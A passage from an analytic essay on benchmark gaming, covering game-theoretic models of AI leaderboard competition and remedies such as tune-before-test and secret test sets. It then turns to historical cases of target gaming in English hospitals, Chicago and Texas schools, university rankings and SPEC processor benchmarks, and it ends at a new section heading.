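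Buyers also have to notice when a model is worse than its score suggested. A programmer can see within days whether a model's code runs, but someone who asks for medical advice may never find out that it was wrong. Testing several models takes work, and *Datasets* describes how practitioners can rely on the leaderboard instead, although they also care about things like cost. A buyer who simply picks the top model relies on other buyers to punish developers whose scores don't reflect quality. Chen and colleagues assume in their model that a higher rank by itself brings more users and attention. If that is mostly true, buyers put little pressure on developers to make scores reflect quality. Usage data can help show how closely buyers follow quality rather than rank.

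### What the older contests held fixed

The optimists' case is weakest for language models, where people now most want to apply it. Much of their evidence comes from contests such as TIMIT, ImageNet and the Netflix Prize, which gave every entrant the same training set, so a better score usually meant a better method. Language-model benchmarks typically supply only the test, and developers train their models on whatever data they like.

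Developers can now decide how much to prepare for each benchmark. This mainly weakens the argument that rankings can be trusted even when scores are inflated. When entrants had the same training data, they had much the same chance to prepare, so their scores were likely to be inflated by similar amounts. Hardt compares the current situation to an exam in which a weaker student beats a better one by cramming.

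The results on repeated testing are also narrower than they seem, because they apply only to what someone can learn about hidden answers by watching scores. The Ladder limits that learning by withholding scores. Neither restrains a developer whose training data contains the questions, or who has trained a model on thousands of similar ones. The argument from buyers doesn't depend on a shared training set, but it has the least evidence behind it. Hardt would rather restore equal preparation by giving every model the same task-specific training just before the test.

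## The view that the rules of the contest decide

Hardt's proposal treats gaming as a result of how organisers run a benchmark, and several economists and computer scientists take the same approach. They argue that the same competitors will game a score under one set of rules and do real work under another, so whether competition does harm depends on the rules. The rules they study include what each rank is worth, how much competitors know about the test beforehand, and what the organiser does to a model before scoring it. An organiser can also restrict near-duplicate entries, which Hays and colleagues study as a problem for Arena.

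### When overtaking pays

Chen and colleagues work this view out in most detail for AI leaderboards. In their game each developer already has a model of fixed quality θ, which the organiser cannot observe. The developer chooses how much effort e to spend on preparing the model for one benchmark, for example by training it on similar questions. Preparation raises the score but leaves the quality unchanged, and it costs c(e). A model in rank r earns its developer a reward Rᵣ, so the developer ends up with

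Rᵣ − c(e)

The game rests on three assumptions about scores. First, with equal preparation, the better model scores higher. Second, each extra unit of preparation raises the score by no more than the one before, and scores eventually level off. Third, a weaker model needs more preparation than a stronger one to reach a given score, and the difference never shrinks as the score rises.

If nobody prepares, the models stand in order of quality. The cheapest way for a developer to gain is then to prepare just enough to pass the model directly above. Call that effort eᵣ. Nobody has a reason to start if, at every rank below the first,

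c(eᵣ) ≥ Rᵣ₋₁ − Rᵣ

A pure equilibrium is a set of definite choices that no developer would want to change alone. The game has one only if, at every rank, narrowly overtaking the next model costs at least as much as the extra reward for doing so.

Suppose developers A and B have models that would score 80 and 78 without preparation. First place is worth $10 million more than second, each extra point costs either developer $2 million, and A wins ties. B spends a little over $4 million to take the lead. A responds, and they keep passing each other until A reaches 83. B would have to spend more than $10 million to beat that, so B stops preparing. A then no longer needs to spend $6 million to stay ahead, so A stops too, and B can again take the lead for a little over $4 million. If first place were worth only $4 million more than second, B would not have started preparing.

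Chen and colleagues also prove that if the contest settles into a pure equilibrium, stronger models rank above weaker ones. If a weaker model ranked above a stronger one, its developer must think the higher place worth the extra effort. The stronger model's developer could take that place with no more extra effort, and so would do the same. Once the models are in the right order, the developer in last place gains nothing from preparing and stops. The next developer up then no longer needs to prepare to keep its place, so it stops too, and so on to the top. The only possible pure equilibrium is therefore one in which nobody prepares.

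They conclude that leaderboards are more likely to cause endless spending on small leads than to settle on a wrong ranking. This is only partly reassuring, because the proof covers only developers who each pick one fixed level of effort. If A and B can choose at random, as poker players do when they vary their bluffs, the example does have an equilibrium. Each developer does nothing 40% of the time and otherwise aims for a random score between 80 and 83. The weaker model then comes first 42% of the time.

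The result also depends on rewards that jump from one rank to the next. Chen and colleagues point out that a winner-take-all prize concentrates the temptation at the top and a top-ten list concentrates it around tenth place, while rewards that fall smoothly weaken it everywhere. The temptation is greatest when models have similar scores, as on old benchmarks that every leading model has nearly mastered and new ones that every model fails. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, replace the rank prizes with a payoff that depends on how often a model wins head-to-head comparisons. A tiny lead then brings only a tiny reward, and a pure equilibrium exists if the returns to investment diminish fast enough. But the developers in their model invest in real abilities, so we can't draw conclusions about gaming from this equilibrium.

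### Training every model before the test

An AI benchmark's organiser rarely controls what first place is worth, but can make it harder to overtake a higher-ranked model. Hardt's tune-before-test method gives every model the same training before the test. This brings unprepared models closer to prepared ones, and because returns diminish, any further preparation adds little. Chen and colleagues prove that more of this common training never makes overtaking easier. With enough of it, the condition above holds at every rank, nobody prepares, and the models finish in order of quality.

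They illustrated the effect with five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and treated size as a stand-in for quality. The benchmark was Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They trained each model for up to 3,000 steps, with eight examples per step, and fitted a curve to its scores. Without common training, 18 extra steps would let one model overtake another. After 3,000 steps of common training, overtaking would take at least 384,668 extra steps, or about three million examples.

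The larger number comes from extending the curves to more than 100 times the longest training run, so it is best read as "a great deal". A little common training may be enough. Chen and colleagues estimate that if moving up one place were worth 1,000 training steps to a developer, about four steps of common training would deter even the developer most tempted to game the benchmark. The estimate uses the same curves, and models that differ in size by a factor of two or more. On HellaSwag, another of the nine benchmarks they tried, the smaller models could not catch up however long they trained, so nobody would have had reason to game it, but Chen and colleagues expect real rivals to be much closer in quality. Their assumptions about scores held on most of the nine benchmarks, with a few anomalies.

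They acknowledge other limits. Their game leaves out the noise in real scores, developers' uncertainty about how good their rivals are, and differences in budget. Tune-before-test takes up the organiser's computing time and may make it harder to distinguish what a model can already do from how well it adapts. The developer of a closed model would also have to let the organiser train it.

The choice of training data also matters a good deal. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the collection. Many benchmarks have no training set, and MMLU's is largely reading comprehension, although the benchmark tests knowledge.

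Wang and Heckel propose a version that needs only one solved example. The model is first trained on that example, then on the benchmark's questions without the answers. It attempts each question several times, and the training rewards attempts that match its most common answer. Changing the solved example moved accuracy on MATH500 by less than one point. Wang and Heckel applied this procedure to a Qwen mathematics model and to several models that other researchers had made by training it further to improve its reasoning. In published scores, these models beat the original by 27 points on average. After all the models had received the same training, the lead almost vanished, although one that had been trained on the output of a stronger model kept an advantage.

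Wang and Heckel infer that much of the published progress came from familiarity with the task. Giving all the models the same training may instead have taught the original model what the others had already learned, which would mean the improvement was real but easy to achieve. Customers receive a model as its developer left it, so someone with mathematics problems to solve would have done better with one of the improved versions. Tune-before-test is more useful to researchers choosing a model to train further than to buyers choosing one to use as it is.

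### Keeping the test secret

An organiser can also hide what developers should prepare for. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine an organiser who wants models to be good at every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. Developers may know of others from their own private tests.

When the organiser publishes a fixed set of tasks, developers train for that set because, much like the teacher in the multitask model, they earn nothing for improving at anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no published set is safe if it leaves something out, because the omitted task may matter a great deal. Developers can neglect omitted tasks without cheating, since they do get better at the listed ones and may never have seen the test questions.

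Now suppose the organiser keeps the list secret and scores each model on one task drawn from it at random. A developer then does best by training for every task that might come up, in proportion to how likely each one seems. Imagine a developer with 90 days to divide between mathematics, coding and medicine, and the same diminishing returns in each. If the published list contains only mathematics and coding, each of those gets 45 days and medicine gets none. If the list is secret and the developer thinks all three subjects are equally likely, each gets 30 days. If the organiser has no medical test, medicine still gets its 30 days, because the developer overestimates what is on the list.

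The scheme therefore depends on what developers believe. Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society is at most 4B × D, where B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a single task and D measures, from 0 to 1, how far the developer's expectations are from the tasks' real importance. A developer who is sure that the secret test covers only mathematics and coding will train as if the organiser had published the test.

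Secrecy also wears off, because developers find out after each round which tasks came up. An organiser who draws more tasks gets a less noisy score but reveals more. With k tasks per round and N possible tasks in all, the guaranteed limit on the loss after t rounds grows in proportion to

kt / (kt + N)

If there are 400 possible tasks and the organiser draws four each round, the limit reaches 9% of its maximum after 10 rounds and 50% after 100. With 32 tasks a round, it reaches 44% after 10. In practice, an organiser who tests a commercial model through its developer's own servers reveals the questions to the developer every time.

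Truong and colleagues propose that the organiser keep changing the test by looking for neglected tasks, for example in users' complaints, and shifting part of the test towards them. They simulated this with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro and an organiser who was aware of four of the eight skills involved. When the test never changed, the loss kept growing. When the organiser moved 10% or 20% of the test's weight to newly found gaps each round, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating the test slowly, which they say is what many benchmarks do by default. But adding tasks takes work. HELM, a collection of benchmarks run from Stanford, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds a year.

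Noise may be the harder problem. Truong and colleagues give a formula for the number of tasks that best balances noise against leakage:

k = σa / (√a − σ)

Here σ is the spread of a model's results across tasks, and a is N multiplied by the share of the test that changes each round. For 400 pass-or-fail tasks, with σ = 0.5 and a tenth of the test changing each round, the formula gives a draw of about three tasks. A score based on three such tasks has a standard error of about 29 percentage points, which is too large to separate close rivals. The formula gives noise and leakage equal weight, so an organiser who wants to publish a ranking would have to draw many more tasks and accept that the test would leak sooner.

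A hidden test can also reward the wrong things. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. When the simulated organiser stopped publishing the tasks and their weights, scores matched customers' satisfaction more closely on most benchmarks but less closely on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden weights favoured. The four researchers, three of whom had also worked on *Strategic Evaluation*, offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses and don't claim that it predicts real markets.

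These remedies also assume that the organiser has no stake in the result. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that companies gain from steering benchmark design towards their own strengths, and gain more as the stakes rise. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that developers had helped to create, which suggests that companies have opportunities to do this. Secrecy would make such steering harder to notice, and Truong and colleagues concede that private benchmarks are harder to audit. Tune-before-test would give a biased organiser another way to influence the result, because the choice of training data alone can move a score by 16 points.

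### Steeper or flatter prizes

Qiu and colleagues recommend steeper prizes, because in their model these favour creative over mechanical work. However, if large gaps between ranks provoke overtaking, flatter rewards should reduce it. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) tested the model's prediction in *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*, an earlier version of their Kaggle paper. They inferred each contestant's effort from the path of their scores, taking a steady climb as a sign of creative work and ups and downs as a sign of fiddling with settings. They counted a contest as steep if it had three prizes or fewer. Scores climbed more steadily in the steep contests, and the difference was larger for more able contestants.

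This is weak evidence. The number of prizes doesn't show how the money was divided. All the entrants in a contest also face the same prizes, so the effect of prizes is very hard to separate from other differences between contests. In the same analysis, steep prizes appear to raise final scores by about 37 points on a scale that ends at 100, which is far too much to believe. The comparison between contestants within a contest is more trustworthy. It suggests that steep prizes go with a wider gap in creative effort between more and less able contestants, which fits the theory but doesn't show that everyone becomes more creative.

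Qiu and colleagues did not use the technique counts in the later version to test the effect of prizes. The average program contained about 13 mechanical techniques and one creative one. An extra creative technique was associated with a score 0.86 points higher, and an extra mechanical one with a score 0.05 points higher. If the counts are right, mechanical work added little to scores in these contests. But the counts are rough, because when a stronger language model rechecked the techniques that the first model had labelled creative, it agreed on only 63% of them.

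The two theories conflict less than their advice does, because they describe different situations. In Chen and colleagues' game, the models are finished before the contest starts, so effort can improve only the score, and a bigger prize leads to more gaming. Qiu and colleagues' contestants can still improve their work. A Kaggle contest that runs for months looks more like Qiu's case, while a developer with a finished model and a few weeks until launch looks more like Chen's. Over several generations of models, a developer can both game the score and improve the models, and the effect of a bigger prize again depends on whether gaming displaces research.

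The two papers also make different assumptions about what competitors know. In Qiu and colleagues' model, contestants can't tell how able their rivals are, and luck affects the results. The contest has a pure equilibrium even though prizes depend on rank. This suggests that the endless overtaking in Chen and colleagues' game depends heavily on the assumption that everyone knows exactly how much effort it takes to pass the next rival. But the less able contestants still game the score in Qiu and colleagues' equilibrium.

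### Where the three views disagree about the facts

Researchers can check much of what pessimists, optimists and those who stress the rules disagree about, such as whether higher scores hold up on an unseen test. Pessimists expect much of the gain to disappear when the stakes are high, while optimists expect scores to fall but the ranking to mostly hold. If the rules decide, the damage should vary between contests and be worst where the questions were public and entrants had unequal chances to prepare. An unseen test can't settle everything, because new questions of the same kind expose contamination but not training on the test task. A model drilled on thousands of similar problems will do well on the new ones too.

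Researchers also need to know how much inflation comes from selection. Singh and colleagues show by simulation that a developer who tests several versions on Chatbot Arena and publishes only the best can overtake a rival whose models are better on average, even without special training for any version. If luck explains most of the inflation, the published version should lose part of its lead when retested, and a rule requiring developers to publish every result would help a lot. Disclosure will change little if the cause is preparation, in which case the second score will be close to the first.

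The models above all leave out sabotage and let competitors raise only their own scores. If real rivals often sabotage each other, Qiu and colleagues' steep prizes could do more harm than good, since large prize gaps between ranks should encourage sabotage too. An organiser can ignore the problem where rivals cannot interfere with each other's work.

It remains unclear what happens to qualities that nobody scores. In the multitask model they can either be neglected or improve, while Truong and colleagues expect a published list to be especially bad for them. Raman and colleagues found some evidence that a shared test need not make every product alike. In data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, developers improved most in the categories where they lagged but kept their particular strengths. Usage also spread across more developers. But Arena's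 voters judge all of those categories, so the finding is little evidence of what happens to a quality that no leaderboard measures.

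## Hospitals, schools and universities judged by numbers

Hospitals and schools competed for published scores long before AI developers did, so researchers have had time to study what happened to the patients and pupils. The most useful studies compare the scores with a measure that hospitals and schools could not easily manipulate, such as deaths, a supervised retest or pupils' earnings years later.

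### Star ratings in English health care

From 2001 the English health department published a yearly star rating for each National Health Service trust, an organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services. The rating covered about 50 kinds of target, and a few key ones counted most. A bad rating shamed the trust publicly, and its managers could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this system "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet production planning.

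The published figures improved sharply. Since 1996 the government had wanted ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some services managed only 40%. In 2002–03 the target began to count towards services' star ratings, and by the end of that year even the worst service managed nearly 70%. The target had not changed, so the higher stakes probably explain much of the improvement, although NHS spending was also growing fast.

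Some ambulance services improved their recorded response times more than their actual ones. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes. In an accurate record, the number of calls falls unevenly as the response time gets longer. A corrected record has a spike at eight minutes, which suggests that someone moved calls from the minute after. Trusts also had some choice over which calls to count, and the share they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

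Emergency departments had four hours to admit patients or send them home. Surveys by the British Medical Association found that many hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their waiting times. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. One trust put trolleys in hallways and called them beds to meet a separate limit on waits for a bed.

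In 2004–05, official figures showed hospitals meeting the four-hour limit for 96% of patients. In an independent survey, only 77% of patients said they had got through within four hours, up from 69% two years earlier. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but the rise suggests that some of the improvement was real. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of it was genuine, because much of the data came from the trusts themselves and nobody audited it systematically.

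### England and Scotland

Waiting lists for planned operations allow a better test. The maximum wait in England fell from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to the Office of Health Economics (OHE). In March 2003, when England's limit was 12 months, hardly anyone on its lists had waited longer, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which published star ratings.

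England might have had shorter waits than Scotland even without targets, so *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared how waits changed in each country. Suppose long waits fell from 20% to 8% of the list in England and from 15% to 13% in Scotland. England improved by 12 points and Scotland by two, so the method attributes the 10-point difference to the targets. This works if the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The study compared the proportions waiting over six, nine and 12 months, and found that the English regime reduced long waits relative to Scotland. The results varied between published and unpublished data, but both showed a reduction.

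The reported fall in long waits still rests on hospitals' own records. Bevan and Hood report that national auditors found nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In 2002 another audit body spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 of them, with evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. If that rate was typical, deliberate misreporting was too rare to explain so large a fall.

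Accurate waiting times could also hide harm. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. A parliamentary committee reported that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

### What a pile-up at the limit shows

When a reward depends on staying under a limit, results tend to cluster just under it. Economists call this bunching, and they can measure it without data from before the limit existed. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) used bunching to study the four-hour target, using data on 24.7 million visits to English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then hospitals had to meet the limit for 95% of patients. A hospital that missed the target in a given week was fined $300 for every late patient, about twice what it earned from an average visit.

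Gruber and colleagues first counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts for waits that the target was unlikely to affect, those under three hours or well over four. They extended the curve across the gap to estimate how many patients would have left in each interval without a target. If the curve predicts 2,000 departures in the last ten minutes before the limit and the records show 5,000, the excess is 3,000. The records should show a matching shortage after the limit, because those patients would otherwise have left later. Gruber and colleagues chose the upper end of the gap, 400 minutes, so that the excess and the shortage were equal.

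A spike at four hours can come from a clerk changing a time from 4:10 to 3:59 or from a doctor seeing the patient sooner, so it doesn't by itself show harm or a false record. Gruber and colleagues looked for altered times by examining the last digit of each wait. Accurate times end in every digit about equally often, and fewer than 1% of the records looked false by this test. Hospitals also paid large fines that they could have avoided by altering a few more records. In 2011–12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points. It would also be strange for hospitals to keep missing the target if they could easily invent the times. National Health Executive's *New research lays waiting time target failures bare* reports that when the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, reviewed the four-hour target in 2024, English hospitals as a group had not met it since 2015.

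Finding out what happened to the patients takes another step. Those who leave just before the limit include some whom the target has hurried along, and people with longer waits tend to be sicker. More of them would need a hospital bed even if the target had no effect on treatment. Let ρ be the share of patients leaving in the hour before the limit who would have left then anyway. If the target only moved people, the admission rate in that hour would be

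ρ × A + (1 − ρ) × B

A is the admission rate among patients who would have left in that hour without a target, and B is the rate among those who would have left later. If the first group's share of patients, ρ, is 0.7, and A is 30% and B is 50%, the formula gives an overall admission rate of 36%. If hospitals admit 41%, the extra five percentage points are due to the target changing doctors' decisions.

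The real difference was close to that, at 4.6 points. The extra patients got no significant additional treatment on the wards, so hospitals seem to have admitted many of them to end their recorded wait. These admissions helped raise the cost of care by about 5%. Yet the target cut waits by an average of 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and their 30-day death rate fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. Hospitals could not adjust the death rate, which came from national records.

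Gruber and colleagues then asked whether the shorter waits or the extra admissions had saved lives. Waits and death rates fell most for patients with the most serious conditions, although these patients had no more extra admissions than others. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but deaths fell by about as much. Both patterns suggest that faster care saved lives, rather than the extra admissions.

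The estimate assumes that the patients whom hospitals hurried were typical of everyone who would have waited more than four hours. The hurried patients were of similar age but had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was. The study also takes the hospitals' staff and computer systems as given. It can't show how much the whole policy achieved, because many departments reorganised after the target arrived and there are no systematic data from before then.

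This fits poorly with a strict reading of Campbell's law, since the target distorted medical decisions and still helped patients. One reason may be that long waits are themselves dangerous, so hospitals that shortened them removed a cause of death, whatever their motive. Raising an examination mark has no such direct effect on what a pupil knows.

### Cheating teachers in Chicago

In 1996 Chicago's public schools began to attach consequences to a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics. A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and pupils in some grades had to pass to move up. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers or administrators who had cheated, for example by changing pupils' wrong answers, using every pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000, for more than 40,000 class-years.

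They relied on two signs. The first was a large gain that soon disappeared, because a pupil whose teacher has corrected the answers hasn't learned anything. They ranked each class's gain from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and ranked the same pupils' gain again a year later. Their measure was

(this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)²

A class that ranks 0.95 and then 0.10 scores 1.71. If a good teacher gets the class to 0.95 and the pupils then make average progress, it scores 1.15.

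The other sign was strange answers. Jacob and Levitt looked for blocks of identical answers unlikely to occur by chance, and for answers that were too similar across the class, especially on a few questions. They also looked for pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. In most classes, strange answers and large, short-lived gains were barely related. But such gains were sharply more common among the classes with the strangest answers. They extended the trend from the middle of the ranking and treated the excess above it as cheating, much as the hospital study treated the excess before four hours.

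They estimated that cheating occurred in about 4–5% of classes each year, or between 3.4% and 5.6% depending on where they set the cut-offs. The true rate was probably higher, because their method missed more than 40% of the classes in which, as a trial, they had changed six answers for half the pupils. The method rarely flagged good teaching as cheating, picking out only 2% of classes in which they had simulated a similar gain from real learning.

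Cheating rose after 1996, but only where the new rules put pressure on teachers. In classes well below average, the two policies each raised the rate of cheating on a given test by about half a percentage point, compared with an overall rate of 1.1%. Classes well above average showed no significant change. The stakes were modest. The city closed and restaffed no elementary schools under the probation policy in those years, and teachers' pay did not depend on whether pupils moved up.

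In 2002 the city let the two economists choose classes for a retest. Specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version of the test three to four weeks after the original and closely guarded the answer sheets. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results in points, and a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year. The table shows reading scores, except in the last row, which combines reading and mathematics.

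| Classes | Gain on the original test | Change on the retest | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange answers, large gain | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Strange answers, no unusual gain | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Normal answers, large gain | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

The classes suspected of cheating lost more than half their gain on the retest, while classes with large gains and normal answers lost nothing. Pupils may have tried less hard because the retest didn't count, but the randomly chosen classes fell by only 2.3 points, so effort explains little of the drop. In mathematics, both groups of suspected classes also fell sharply. The suspected classes with large gains still kept an above-average gain, perhaps because some of their teachers had taught well or hadn't cheated on every part of the test. The other suspected classes were left with a gain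 less than half the city's average.

The false scores may have harmed pupils later. *Do the Cheated Ever Prosper?* finds some evidence that pupils whose teachers altered their scores in middle school were more likely to drop out of high school than similar pupils.

### When a second test disagrees

The Chicago retest could expose altered answers, but not narrow teaching, which raises scores on any version of the same test. Detecting narrow teaching requires a different test of the same subject, preferably one with no rewards or penalties attached to the results.

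Kentucky introduced a demanding state test in the early 1990s. By 1998 the state's teachers stood to share millions of dollars in bonuses, and schools that failed to improve could face outside intervention (Education Week, 1998). Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. The teachers credited their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

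In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared Kentucky's state test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that a sample of pupils take and that has no consequences for their schools. Because the tests have different scales, researchers divide each gain by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. A rise of 10 points on a test with a standard deviation of 20 counts as 0.5. Fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, a very large gain, while scores on the national test did not improve. In mathematics, scores rose on both tests, but the state gains were about four times as large.

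Part of the difference may reflect real learning, because a state test may cover material that the national test leaves out. Results on the national test can also be distorted. Kentucky left some pupils with learning disabilities out of the national sample, and the Lexington Institute's *Can Americans Trust Their National Report Card?* questions whether the state's later gains on the national test were genuine. If leaving those pupils out raised Kentucky's average on the national test, its state test scores were even more inflated than the comparison suggests.

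Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, disputes the usual explanation for such gaps, that high stakes inflate scores. In the late 1980s John Cannell reported that American educators were widely manipulating tests and their results. Phelps objects that later researchers cited Cannell's reports as evidence for the usual explanation, when the reports pointed to cheating and lax security. The cause affects the remedy, because locking up the test papers stops a teacher from copying out the questions but not from spending the year on the topics most likely to come up.

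### Texas pupils as adults

In Texas, too, scores rose much faster on the state test than on the national one during the 1990s, according to *RAND versus RAND* in Education Next. David Deming, Sarah Cohodes, Jennifer Jennings and Christopher Jencks used a better second measure than the national test in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), following pupils from Texas high schools into college and work. The state rated each school largely by the proportion of pupils who passed its test, and the pressure on a school depended on how close it was to the next rating up or down. The researchers could therefore compare pupils whose schools were under more or less pressure.

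Pupils did better on the test when their school risked the lowest rating. They were also more likely to go to college and finish a four-year degree, and they earned more at age 25. In schools under pressure to reach a higher rating, pupils did not benefit overall, and low-scoring pupils later had less education and lower earnings. These schools put more of their low-scoring pupils into special education, where their results did not count.

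The same test therefore helped some pupils and harmed others. A school in danger of the lowest rating had to get many pupils to pass and perhaps had little choice but to teach them, while a school just short of a better rating could reach it by removing a few weak results. In the terms of the earlier model, teaching and gaming competed for a school's effort, and schools chose whichever earned the rating with less of it. A large gap between scores on two tests also doesn't prove that pupils gained nothing, since some Texas pupils got lasting benefits while the state's scores looked inflated.

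### Universities and rank

Universities compete for a limited number of places at the top of a ranking, whereas every hospital could meet the four-hour target. *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American universities and law schools every year, using reputation surveys and data that the institutions largely supply themselves.

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed law school deans, professors and staff for *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). They found schools trying to raise their rankings in ways that did not require reporting false figures. Schools shifted scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high admission-test scores, which counted in the ranking. Some moved applicants with lower scores into part-time programmes, whose students the ranking left out at the time. Others gave temporary jobs to their own graduates to raise their employment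 rate.

Espeland and Sauder found that people asked to judge the reputations of nearly 200 law schools know little about most of them and may fall back on earlier rankings. When they do, a good rank improves a school's reputation, which helps it rank well again the next year. Reputation may therefore not be an independent check, even though schools can't fill in that part of the form themselves.

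Columbia University was joint second in the *U.S. News* national ranking when Michael Thaddeus, one of its mathematics professors, checked its figures in February 2022. Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Using the university's public course directory, Thaddeus put the figure between 62.7% and 66.9%. In September Columbia admitted that it had misreported class sizes and the qualifications of its teachers, and *U.S. News* placed it 18th. The fall doesn't reflect the errors alone, because Columbia had declined to submit new data that year and the magazine had to use other sources. The errors also don't prove that anyone intended to deceive.

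### Stakes, checks and second measures

Stakes affect how people respond to targets. Ambulance services missed their target for years until their star ratings depended on it, and cheating in Chicago rose in the classes where low scores could now bring penalties. But the size of the stakes doesn't predict whether people will do better work or game the score. English managers could lose their jobs and their hospitals paid heavy fines, yet patients benefited from shorter waits. In Chicago, more teachers cheated in response to a threat that the city hardly carried out.

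In nearly every case the competitors produced the data used to judge them. Ambulance services recorded their own response times, universities filled in the magazine's forms, and Chicago's schools kept their pupils' answer sheets long enough to "clean" them of stray marks. Chicago retested about 100 classes a year, but Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in a decade in which cheating on the test had led to punishment. They thought proper safeguards could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at fairly low cost. But an auditor would have found nothing false in a Texas school's special education list or a law school's part-time programme, because the schools had really made those changes.

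Only a second measure could show whether the underlying outcome had improved. Such measures confirmed a benefit in English emergency departments but found little or none to match Kentucky's reading scores. In Chicago, they separated classes with real gains from classes with false ones. In Texas, they showed that some students had benefited and others had been harmed, a difference that didn't appear in the test scores. Universities have no comparable measure because their students don't take a common test at the end of a degree. It is therefore easy to show that the ranking changed how universities spend money and choose students, but very hard to tell whether anyone is better educated as a result.

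## Product tests for processors, phones and cars

Makers of processors, phones and cars also compete on published tests, and like AI developers they often run the tests themselves. But their products stay on sale after the scores appear, so a rival or a journalist can buy one and repeat the test. This makes gaming easier to expose than in a hospital, where nobody can go back and measure last year's ambulance times again.

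### Compilers tuned to the test

In 1988 computer companies founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) to replace speed claims that buyers could not compare. Its first test suite, released in October 1989, contained ten programs, including a circuit simulator. For each program, a tester divided the running time on an old reference machine by the running time on the machine being tested. The overall score was the geometric mean of these ratios, the tenth root of their product.

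One of the ten programs, matrix300, only multiplied matrices and spent 99% of its time on a single line of code. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook passage, describes the effect of giving IBM's workstation a better compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor. Matrix300 became more than nine times as fast, reaching 730 times its speed on the reference machine. Eight of the other nine programs hardly changed, and the fastest of the nine ran at about 140 times its speed on the reference machine.

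Making one of ten programs s times as fast multiplies the overall score by

s^(1/10)

With s = 9, the score rises by about 25%. The computer would have looked a quarter faster to a buyer, although most programs ran at the same speed as before.

The compiler used a technique called cache blocking, which reorders a calculation so that the processor finishes with a block of numbers while they are still in its fastest memory. In *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, a September 1992 magazine article, Case calls the technique legitimate and useful in many settings but objects that matrix300 counted for too much in the score. Computers did run faster for people who multiplied large matrices, but the score overstated the gain for everyone else. Matrix300 also had its input numbers written into the program, so an aggressive compiler could work out much of the answer in advance and skip most of the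 calculation when the test ran.

SPEC dropped matrix300 from its 1992 suite, which had 20 programs and read its input from files. Case compared scores from the old and new suites on floating-point programs, which calculate with fractional numbers. An IBM workstation scored 40% lower on the new suite, and a Sun workstation scored 17% lower. If two such machines had tied on the old suite, the Sun would have led by 38% on the new one. Some of that difference comes from the nine new floating-point programs, which may have suited the Sun, but Hardt warns of this kind of reversal when competitors have prepared unequally. Many manufacturers kept quoting the old scores, which were usually higher.

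The 1992 suite also had a weak spot, a program called eqntott. In January 1996 Intel admitted that a bug in a test version of its compiler had inflated its integer scores since the previous September. According to a copy of Intel's statement on CPU Shack, using that compiler on eqntott had raised the overall score by 15–18%. The suite had six integer programs, so eqntott must have run more than twice as fast to raise the score that much alone. Down To Earth's *A slip of speed* (1996) put the exaggeration at about 10% and reported that Intel's competitor Motorola had found it. SPEC had already replaced the suite before Intel's admission. A month before the admission, Weicker (1995) had used eqntott in *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence* to explain why SPEC needs to update its benchmarks.

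### General improvements and benchmark specials

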